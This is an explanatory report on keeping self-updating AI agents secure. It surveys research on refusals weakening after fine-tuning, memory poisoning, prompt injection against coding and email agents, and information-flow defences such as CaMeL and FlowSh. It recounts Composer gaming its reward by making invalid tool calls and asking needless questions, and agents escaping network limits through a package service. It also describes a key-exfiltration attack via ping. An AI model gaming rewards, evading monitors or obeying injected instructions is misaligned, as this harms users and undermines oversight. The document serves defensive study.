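The researchers ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, as the company approached collapse. Violations increased over time both with and without memory, because there were more emails and their subjects had become more sensitive, so simply counting violations would have been misleading. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved copies of it at different stages, put the same questions to each copy, and compared the answers with those of an agent that had no memory. The results are good evidence that memory adds risk, but many of the questions came from a set that had already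 caused trouble in a trial run, so the results don't show how often a typical user would meet the problem.

### When training changes the weights

The evidence on weights comes mainly from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

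One of the requests was for instructions on robbing a bank. Llama-3.1-8B refused it at first, but gave a plan after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. It still refused when the same amount of training used school mathematics problems instead.

Fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the main experiment that used it, and fine-tuning on a collection of programming instructions did so in 15 of 21. Mathematics and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance with harmful requests by only a few percentage points, although the mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. The largest increase was in a version of Llama-3.1-8B, which complied with 0.7 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 84.4 per cent afterwards.

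Chance also affected the results. The team trained most combinations of model and data three times, changing only the random seed. The three results typically differed by 5 points, but in one case by 26. A provider that tests one checkpoint therefore can't assume that another trained from the same model and data will behave the same way.

A model can also stop refusing most harmful requests while its other skills change little. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests. After only 100 harmless examples, compliance rose to as much as 85.7 per cent. In a parallel experiment, the same amount of fine-tuning lowered accuracy on science questions by only about 10 per cent. A release check that measures only the quality of a model's ordinary work could easily miss such a change.

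The fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. Cao and colleagues trained a simple detector to tell the two apart using each original model's internal activity. The same detector still worked almost perfectly on all 138 fine-tuned versions when it was applied to the activity at the end of the request. Fine-tuning had changed the activity slightly later, just before the model began its answer, making harmful requests look more like harmless ones. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method, and found that a few safety examples were enough to restore refusals.

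Shao and colleagues studied models that train themselves. In a method called Absolute Zero, one model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. They tested the model's safety every 10 steps over 200 training steps and saw it decline gradually. For one model trained this way, an extra round of safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training. Retraining may not require a person to order it. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* described experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model that powered it.

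Behaviour can also shift when an automatic process revises the steps around a model. Shao and colleagues let software optimise how an agent writes code, and the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The optimised procedure produced three answers and picked the best, which seemed harmless, but the selection step sometimes chose a more detailed answer that was also more harmful.

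### Two lessons Composer was not meant to learn

Cursor's Composer is the best public example of a product that learns in use. Cursor updates the model's weights based on users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues describe two episodes of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls. At first, Cursor discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer was never penalized for one. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

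In the second episode, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of responses with an edit fell steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Both are cases of drift, a change in behaviour across versions, whether intended or not. Neither involved an attacker or was a security failure. Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes such tricks easier to catch, because users notice when their work isn't done, while a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. That is reasonable for missing edits but less reassuring for a leaked key. If the hypothetical assistant leaked the database key while making a good edit,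 the developer would probably accept the edit, and the update would reward the leak along with it.

### Planted memories and misleading ratings

A single rating from a user can change how an agent that learns through memory behaves. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on 10 questions after every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. After that, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The simulated customer wasn't trying to corrupt the agent, but a dishonest one could leave the same rating on purpose.

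Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. According to Search Engine Journal, the links sat behind buttons offering to summarise a page, and the hidden part of the prompt told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft reviewed links that appeared in email over 60 days and found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

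These figures count attempts, not how many assistants stored the instruction or gave different advice because of it. Still, they show that memory poisoning doesn't require a specialist attacker. The companies involved apparently just wanted more recommendations.

### Updates that help

Some of the fine-tuned versions that Cao and colleagues tested complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, so learning doesn't always weaken a system. In one version of Gemma-3-12B, compliance fell from 7.3 to 1.7 per cent, although the training data had nothing to do with safety. Most of the other improvements were only a percentage point or two. The larger gains in these studies came from deliberate repairs, such as the safety examples that Guo and colleagues used, and the repairs mostly restored refusals that earlier training had weakened.

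Damage can also disappear without intervention. *DoppelVet* (2026) followed agents through ten rounds of self-updating, each starting from the last accepted update. Without any safety check, 30.39 per cent of runs became less safe at some point, but only 7.76 per cent were still less safe at the end. Later updates had apparently undone much of the harm. Zhao and colleagues found a lasting rise instead, perhaps because an update can replace a bad change, while stored notes accumulate. An attacker could still exploit a temporary weakness before a later update removes it.

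The same experiment tested a check that compares each proposed update with the version it would replace. The check cut the share of runs that ever became less safe to 0.43 per cent, and none were less safe at the end. It still let through about 90 per cent of safe updates, and it worked better than methods that examined only the new version.

### From test agents to products in wide use

Composer learns from users by reinforcement learning, but Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their models to imitate written answers and did not test reinforcement learning. It might weaken refusals more or less than imitation does, or affect different refusals. Self-training results from Shao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can do damage, but their model learned from problems it had set itself, not from users.

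The agents in the memory experiments also differ from products. All seven models that Zhao and colleagues used date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently to stored notes. A commercial assistant may have filters and permission checks that would block an action the model attempts. But a product may learn for far more than 800 steps, and from users who include attackers.

The percentages also depend on the test cases. BrowserART consists entirely of harmful behaviours, so a rise from 37 to 50 per cent applies only to harmful requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, that rise adds about 13 harmful outcomes per million requests. A determined attacker, however, can send only harmful requests and would rephrase any that failed. None of the before-and-after comparisons included an attacker who adapted in this way.

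Evidence from live use is only beginning to appear. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) monitored the safety of OpenClaw while it interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Chen and colleagues, little work yet tests whether a repaired agent stays repaired once it starts learning again. Cursor has published how often Composer's edits are kept and how often users complain, but outsiders would also need results from the same attacks on successive checkpoints to estimate how much Composer's security shifts.

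## Which guarantees can stay absolute while the model changes?

If the hypothetical coding assistant runs on a computer with no network connection, it can't send the database key to an outside address. Nobody has to test the current checkpoint to know this, and no update to the model can change it. The best answer to the case against calling a learning system "secure" is to put the guarantee in a part of the system that doesn't learn. The guarantee is then an invariant, a property that holds for every version because something outside the learned part enforces it.

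A programmer who needs to download libraries can't do much on a computer without a network, so researchers have looked for guarantees of the same kind that let an agent keep most of its tools.

### A claim about every possible model

Monday's test of the assistant supports a claim about one model and a list of attacks:

for checkpoint M₁ and each of these 1,000 comments x, the key does not leave the machine.

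An invariant covers far more:

for every model M and every input x, the key does not leave the machine.

Testing can't establish the second claim, because the claim covers models that nobody has trained yet. It needs a proof that assumes nothing about M. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how to get one, using a design borrowed from operating systems. The model only proposes actions, such as opening a file or contacting a server. A separate program, the reference monitor, blocks any proposed action that a written policy forbids. If every action passes through the monitor, and the monitor works correctly, no forbidden action occurs. Neither condition depends on the model, so the guarantee holds however the model changes.

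The invariant therefore survives every update, provided that the update rule can't alter the monitor or the policy.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

A leading design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models and keep untrusted text away from the one that plans. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

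1. The planning model sees the user's request but no emails, files or web pages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that doesn't learn, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter hands the email to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
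4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came out of the email, so it inherits the email's labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that looks at the call and the labels and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy might allow reminders only to trusted addresses and ask the user about any others.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox. Only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything. The attacker could still trick the model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, but the labels do, because they show that the address came from an untrusted email. Computer scientists have studied this kind of label tracking, called information-flow control, since the 1970s.

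The protection reduces the number of tasks the system completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the banking part of AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs (67 per cent) without its policy checks and 18 (37.5 per cent) with them. The runs covered only 16 different tasks, so the true size of the drop is uncertain.

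One of 240 attacks succeeded without the policy checks, and none of 231 succeeded with them. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from keeping untrusted text away from the planner. The checks matter more against attacks the benchmark doesn't include, such as ones designed to change an address inside an otherwise correct plan.

### FIDES and the price of the guarantee

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program in advance, which is hard when the next step depends on an email's contents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that plans one step at a time. Its planner may read a variable, but everything it does afterwards carries that variable's labels, and the policy may block some of those actions. The planner can also query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an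 email requests a meeting, because one bit is too little to carry an attacker's instructions.

With GPT-4o as the model, an undefended agent carried out 152 planted instructions. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. A simple agent with the same checks also stopped every attack, so the main benefit of FIDES is the work it can still do with those checks on. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

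| Type of task | No defence | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Results are worse for banking because many of its tasks consist of reading a file and following the instructions in it. A program that checks only labels can't distinguish paying a bill this way from following an injected instruction.

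The guarantee holds whichever model is used, but the model affects how many tasks the system completes. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. An update to a learning system could likewise make it better or worse at working within the rules without changing what the rules prevent.

### Successors in 2026

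Later designs try to reduce that drawback. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that real products ask a person before risky actions, while benchmarks count a blocked action as a failure. Their agent, Prudentia, gives the planner the labels and policies so it can plan around them. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human approvals than FIDES. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), checks CaMeL's whole plan before the first step runs. If a plan would disconnect a computer without the required approval, CaMeLoT rejects it and shows the planner which path broke the rule.

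FlowSh is the closest fit for a coding assistant. Coding agents work mostly by running commands, whose effects are hard to predict, so *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tracks each command as it runs. A command takes on the labels of every file it opens. A proxy that all network traffic must pass through checks those labels against the destination before forwarding a request. FlowSh holds back changes to files until the command has finished and passed a similar check. It also stores labels with the files, so they still apply in later sessions.

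The team tried 19 attacks with no user available to approve anything. None succeeded, even when the attacker dictated everything the model produced after reading the injected text. This last condition comes close to testing the claim about every possible model, because the attacker in effect replaces the model.

FlowSh is a prototype. According to Kim and colleagues, current coding agents rely mainly on asking for approval and on sandboxes, which confine a program to a fixed list of files and websites.

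### Protecting the database key

With a system like FlowSh, the developer would label the key file as secret and permit no one else to read it. If the hidden comment leads the assistant to read the file and try to send it out, the command takes on the secret label and the proxy blocks the request. If the assistant copies the key into a note, the note inherits the label, so the proxy would still block an attempt to send the key next week. The proxy does this whether the cause was the comment, a stored memory or a bad update.

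This works for every checkpoint only if the rule has no exception for trusted decisions. In one of FlowSh's example policies, secret data may go anywhere as long as the command hasn't depended on untrusted input, since the user presumably wanted it sent. Such exceptions assume that the planner's model is itself trustworthy, as Kolluri and colleagues state. That is doubtful for a learning system, because an attacker may have shaped the current weights through their reactions as a user. That influence puts no untrusted text in the prompt, and no label records it. The safer rule is never to send secret data to an unlisted destination, no matter who or what seems to have asked.

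If the model runs on the provider's servers, a key that appears in its prompt has already left the developer's machine. The developer can avoid this by running the model locally, or by using a design like CaMeL's, in which the planner refers to the key by a variable name without seeing it. In that design, if the quarantined model needed to read the key, it would have to run locally.

Some developers will prefer to list the provider as a permitted reader. If the provider then trains the next checkpoint on its users' sessions, the model might memorise the key and later reveal it to a stranger. Labels attached to files aren't carried over into a model's weights when it trains on the data, so the provider would have to treat training as another destination and keep labelled data out of it.

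### Ways around the monitor

The proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor, which is hard to arrange. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code that is much like the hypothetical one. A prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and send them out using `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for approval before many network commands but not before `ping`, which can carry data out when it looks up the other computer's name.

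The same paper describes how agents in OpenAI's internal tests escaped their network restrictions without any outside attacker. They had access to a shared service for downloading software packages and got it to make other internet requests for them.

The labels can also miss secret information. Suppose a plan sets a flag to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the user's bank balance is low. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks such a flag as secret only if the plan changes it. When the balance is high, the flag stays labeled public, even though its value reveals this. An honest planner is unlikely to write such a plan, but a claim about every possible model has to cover dishonest planners too.

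Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Their computer-checked proof shows that secrets can't affect public results, whatever the model answers. One narrow leak remains, because an observer may learn something about the secrets from whether a program finishes.

Combining protected agents can also break the guarantee. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL. The first fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. The second included a summary in its request to the third. The third treated the entire request as coming from its user and emailed the details to the attacker. The team fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per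 cent with separately protected agents and 0.0 per cent with the fix.

These are serious failures, but they are in ordinary software, so a programmer can patch them and later training won't undo the patch.

### Who writes and widens the policy?

A monitor can enforce its policy perfectly even when the policy is wrong. CaMeL relies on users to write and maintain the rules, which Willison expects many people to find difficult. Some systems have a language model write the rules instead. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, these systems usually don't validate the result, so nothing guarantees that the policy matches what the user meant. Some systems also revise their policies during use. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites Progent, which lets users update the policy through prompts.

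If a model that keeps learning can rewrite the security policy, the policy changes with the model and no longer provides a fixed guarantee. One solution is to let the model remove permissions but never add them. Anything the old policy blocked then stays blocked, and only a person can loosen the rules.

People do loosen these restrictions, though, because a blocked upload annoys somebody immediately, while an unnecessary permission may go unnoticed for years. Label tracking adds to the pressure to loosen them, because anything derived from several sources inherits all their restrictions. After enough mixing, nearly everything is labeled both secret and untrusted, and routine work needs constant exceptions.

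Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests pile up. The falling attention is more worrying than the approval rate, which doesn't prove carelessness on its own because most of the requests may well be harmless. FlowSh limits the damage from a mistaken approval by making an approved network exception last for only one command. Compared with a permissive sandbox that requested approval for everything it couldn't guarantee to be safe, FlowSh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task and 22.5 times fewer per completed command-line task. However, its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on office tasks and 9.7 points lower on command-line tasks.

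### Harm that no label reveals

An attacker can do damage without causing any forbidden action. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The agent then sends the summary to the right person, as planned.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models, and no text on the screen could add a step to its plan. But plans for browsing the web usually include a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement disguised as one could trick the agent into clicking through to the attacker's site. The team expects defences against this to remain probabilistic, because whether a click is harmful depends on what is under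 the pointer.

The attacker might use the hidden comment to ask the coding assistant for a flaw in the project's code instead of the key. The monitor would allow this because the assistant's job is to write code. If the developer accepts and deploys the code, the attacker could read the customer database through the flaw, even though the key never left the machine.

A property can be an invariant if a fixed program can recognise a violation from facts recorded outside the model, such as a file's label or a request's destination, and stop it in time. Examples are "data labelled secret never goes to an unlisted address" and "protected files never change without approval". The provider has to prove such properties once and check them again only when the program or the policy changes.

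The provider can't give an absolute guarantee that the assistant won't write code with planted flaws, because no fixed program can reliably recognise every such flaw without rejecting a lot of good code. It also can't guarantee that the developer will label every secret file and never approve a harmful request. The provider can only estimate how often these failures happen, and the estimate for the code may change with the next checkpoint.

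## How can security be stated as a probability over a period of time?

A provider that can't rule out a leak can still put an upper limit on the probability of one. For the hypothetical coding assistant, the useful number is the chance that the database key leaks within the next 30 days. An attack success rate doesn't give that number directly, because the assistant may face thousands of attempts and go through more than a hundred versions in a month.

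### From one attempt to a thousand

A lucky guess can defeat even a good system, so *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (Cock, 2012) replaced "secure" and "not secure" with "secure with probability p". One property that can hold with probability p is that the attacker doesn't find the secret in fewer than n guesses.

For the coding assistant, let an attempt be any occasion on which the assistant reads the attacker's text while the key is within reach. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of leaking the key, whatever happened in earlier attempts. As with one comment read again and again, the key survives k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one leak is

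1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent after 100 attempts, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 99 per cent after 5,000. A defence that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts is therefore more likely than not to have failed by the 700th.

### What an average of 1 per cent can hide

The formula works only if the attempts are independent. Suppose testers try 100 different hidden comments many times each, and 1 per cent of all attempts succeed. If every comment works one time in a hundred, then 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of leaking the key, whichever comments the attacker uses.

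But perhaps 99 of the comments never work and one always does. In that case, an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen comment 100 times has a 1 per cent chance of success, while an attacker who tries each comment once is certain to succeed. The attacker can then reuse the comment that works on every project where the assistant will read it.

The same ambiguity affects the provider's losses. If each of 1,000 developers has a 1 per cent chance of losing a key in a given month, the provider will lose an average of 10 keys a month. That could mean roughly 10 losses every month, or a 1 per cent chance each month of losing all 1,000 keys at once. A malicious comment in a popular library makes the second pattern more likely. Anthropic makes this point about email, where an attacker can send one message to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

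Real attacks fall somewhere between the two extremes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks, each on the model it had worked against, many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, far more than those models' overall success rates would suggest.

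Some situations are also much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report it published with the model in September 2026, includes a test with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security firm Gray Swan. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With Anthropic's detectors for injected instructions switched on, 2.05 per cent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that same chance of success, independently of the others, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. It did so in 18.

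Other tests show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat give figures for two older Claude models, and Anthropic's card gives figures for two newer ones. The table compares these figures with what the formula predicts from the one-attempt rate. All numbers are percentages.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within several attempts | Prediction if independent |
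|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 33.6 (10 attempts) | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 63 (100 attempts) | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8 | 78.6 (200 attempts) | over 99.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 4.8 (15 attempts) | 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 6.5 (15 attempts) | 8.6 |

The formula, which extrapolates from the one-attempt success rate, overstates the risk in all of these tests. This happens when targets differ in difficulty, because many of the extra attempts go to scenarios where the attack has already succeeded or never will. The formula could instead understate the risk if the attacker's first attempt is clumsy and later ones improve.

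The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. If none of 3,000 attempts has more than a 0.01 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is therefore at most 30 per cent. The 0.01 per cent limit has to hold even for later attempts, when the attacker may have learned more.

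### When each version has its own rate

In a learning system, p changes from one version to the next. Let version 1 have success rate p₁ and face n₁ attempts, version 2 have rate p₂ and face n₂ attempts, and so on. The key survives the whole period only if it survives every version, so its chance of survival is

S = (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × …

For small rates this is very close to

S ≈ exp(−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …))

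where exp(−x) means 2.718… raised to the power −x. The sum in the brackets is the average number of successful attempts to expect over the period.

Suppose attackers make 3,000 attempts in a month, spread evenly. If the success rate stays at 0.01 per cent, the expected number of successes is 0.3, and the chance of at least one is 26 per cent. If the rate rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.05 per cent as the assistant learns, it averages 0.03 per cent, so the expected number is 0.9 and the chance of at least one is 59 per cent. A provider that measured the rate on the first day and assumed it would last would underestimate the risk by more than half. Monday's test of 1,000 comments would be too small to reveal the difference, since it would most likely show no leak at either rate.

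Multiplying the probabilities for each version also treats the versions as independent, which they aren't. To test browser agents, Anthropic had testers develop attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, then ran the same attacks on later models. With the safeguards off, the attacks still worked in 7 of 110 scenarios against Claude Opus 5. Two checkpoints made five hours apart are probably more alike than two named releases, so an attack comment that works on Monday's checkpoint may well work on Friday's. The formula is still useful as long as each p reflects what attackers already know when that version appears.

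### Three limits that are easy to confuse

A provider might promise to keep the attack success rate below 0.03 per cent "for the month". If this limit applies to the average, the provider could meet it despite deploying a very bad version. If 143 of a month's 144 versions have a rate of 0.01 per cent and one has a rate of 2.8 per cent, the average is still just under 0.03 per cent. But an attacker who noticed the bad version and made 100 attempts during the five hours it was deployed would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A limit on the average is useful for estimating total losses from attackers who strike at random times, but it is of little use against an attacker who waits for a bad version.

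The provider could instead promise that no version will ever have more than a 0.03 per cent chance of losing the key in a single attempt. An attacker then could not wait for a version that exceeds this limit. But if the attacker makes 3,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.03 per cent chance of success, the chance of losing the key is still 59 per cent.

The developer wants to limit the chance of any breach, such as to at most 1 per cent over the month, because one leak is enough to expose the customer database even if most attempts fail. With 3,000 attempts in the month, meeting that limit requires an average breach rate of about 1 in 300,000 attempts.

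A limit on any breach is also the hardest of these promises to make, because it depends on the number of attempts, which the provider doesn't control. If attackers make three times as many attempts, the provider could exceed the limit even though the assistant is no weaker. The promise therefore has to include a maximum number of attempts. Given that maximum, a limit on every version guarantees a limit on any breach, by the addition rule above. The length of the period also matters, because a risk of 1 per cent a month comes to about 11 per cent a year.

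### A security claim for the coding assistant

A security claim is a testable statement that specifies the forbidden outcome, the threat model, the limit, the period and the confidence. For the assistant, such a claim could read as follows.

> A developer uses the assistant for ordinary programming on a project from 1 to 30 June. There is at most a 1 per cent chance that, during that period, the database key reaches an address the developer hasn't approved, whether or not anyone notices. The attacker can edit the documentation of one library that the project uses, open ten ordinary accounts with the assistant, and spend 200 hours on skilled work, but has no access to the developer's machine or the provider's. The assistant reads the attacker's text at most 3,000 times, at times the attacker chooses. The 1 per cent limit covers every version in use during the period, with its memory, its filters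 and any other model that answers in its place. The provider makes this claim with 95 per cent confidence.

The 1 per cent is a limit on how often the key may leak, and the 95 per cent describes the strength of the provider's evidence that the limit is met. A provider that makes many claims by the same method should be wrong about no more than one in twenty of them.

The words "whether or not anyone notices" are there because a good attack is hard to notice. In nearly all the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants managed this thousands of times. A provider that counted only the leaks its customers complained about could therefore greatly underestimate how often leaks happen.

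Other models are mentioned because when a request to Fable 5.1 sets off a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's Shade coding test without injection detectors, Opus 4.8 gave 95 per cent of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack in that test came through Opus 4.8, so a claim about Fable 5.1 alone would have been true but nearly useless to a customer.

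"Ordinary programming" matters too, because it limits the claim to one kind of use. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) argues against trying to prove a property of a machine-learned model for all possible data, because the model is only meant to work on some. Wing writes the task as D, M ⊨ P, which means model M has property P given data D. If developers start leaving the assistant to run unattended overnight, D has changed, and the provider needs new evidence even if the model's weights haven't changed.

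This claim would be very hard to meet with a language model alone. On a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions, 5 of 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or about 1 in 1,400. That is one of the best published results, achieved with Anthropic's dedicated injection detectors off, but it is still about 200 times the rate the claim allows. A monitor outside the model, like those that track secret labels, could bring the rate down to that level if it stopped all but 1 in 200 of the model's attempted leaks. So the most believable version of the claim would combine a measured rate for the model with a proof about the monitor.

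### What developers publish

No developer's published figures state security as a probability over a period of time, but some come closer, such as Anthropic's, which give the chance that an attacker succeeds within a certain number of attempts. For Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark, that chance was 0.1 per cent for one attempt, 0.7 per cent for 10 and 1.0 per cent for 15. The lowest figure for another company's model was 9.2 per cent within 15 attempts, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent. A US government study of agent hijacking had already tested repeated attempts in January 2025.

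Reporting how the success rate of attacks grows with repeated attempts isn't yet standard practice. VentureBeat compared the documents that four companies had published by the spring of 2026, and only Anthropic's showed this. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one type of product, Google published no test of prompt injection for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta relied on a public benchmark without repeated attempts.

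Even detailed figures are easy to misread. Anthropic's post on browser agents reports that an adaptive attacker, given 100 attempts in each environment, had a success rate of 1.4 per cent against Opus 4.5 with its safeguards. That is the share of individual attacks that worked. A reader could mistake it for the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works, which would mean much stronger security.

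A customer may also learn little about a model's security in one use from a figure for another. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, attackers got through within 200 attempts 57.1 per cent of the time even with safeguards on.

These figures each describe one version of the system, usually the one the company is about to release, rather than a period of time. To calculate a monthly risk from them, a customer would also need to know how many attempts to expect and how much the rate changes between updates.

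### An attacker isn't a roll of the dice

Probability may seem the wrong tool because attackers choose what they do. They start with their best ideas, drop the ones that fail and learn from the results. An attacker who buys a working comment from another will succeed on the first try, so the average success rate over thousands of worse comments is irrelevant.

Cryptographers state security as a probability using an approach called concrete security. A scheme is secure to a stated degree if no attacker who computes for at most t steps can succeed with a probability above ε. When the attacker has to guess a random key, cleverness doesn't help, because the chance of success comes from the random choice of the key. The limit ε applies to the best possible strategy within t steps.

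Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed something similar for whole computer systems in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993). They drew on reliability engineering, where an engineer might give the probability that a machine will run for 1,000 hours without failing. Hours don't work for security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. They suggested measuring the attacker's effort instead, which includes money, time and ability. This measure can count a bribe of any size, even though a bribe takes no time.

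Let E be the effort that the next breach will take. The security function

R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an attacker who spends effort e. The hazard rate, h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E, measures how likely a breach is with the next small bit of effort, given that none has happened so far. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, then

R(e) = exp(−λe)

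and the average effort to breach is 1/λ. For example, if a breach takes 100 expert hours on average, an attacker who spends 20 hours has an 18 per cent chance of success.

Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the hazard rate would be constant. It should fall if attackers try their most promising ideas first, but rise as they learn. These tendencies might roughly cancel out, especially for an owner who faces many separate attackers. R(e) might also level off above zero, so that some systems would survive unlimited effort. In the extreme case of a computer without a network connection, R(e) stays at 1 against an attacker who needs the network.

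In 1993 there was hardly any evidence on these questions. Littlewood and colleagues suggested experiments with "tame" attackers, and two of them worked with Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues on a pilot, reported in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993). Dziemian and colleagues' competition was a much larger experiment of this kind. For every model, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, as they would with a constant rate. For several models, however, successes became much more frequent between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, probably because participants had found a strategy that worked and were reusing it. One template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A constant rate therefore describes a crowd of attackers reasonably well over several weeks, but poorly in the hours after one of them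 finds a strategy that works.

### How much effort is an attempt?

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort. Gray Swan trained a second version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 without injection detectors, the old version succeeded in 2.68 per cent of its attempts and the new one in 90.93 per cent.

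All the extra effort went into preparation. Littlewood and colleagues had anticipated this and wanted effort to include whatever an attacker learns beforehand, even from practising on a different system. Anthropic calls the new test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers rarely get to do that. Still, a claim that a system withstands 200 attempts means little without a description of how well the attacker prepared, so the model claim above limits hours of skilled work as well as attempts.

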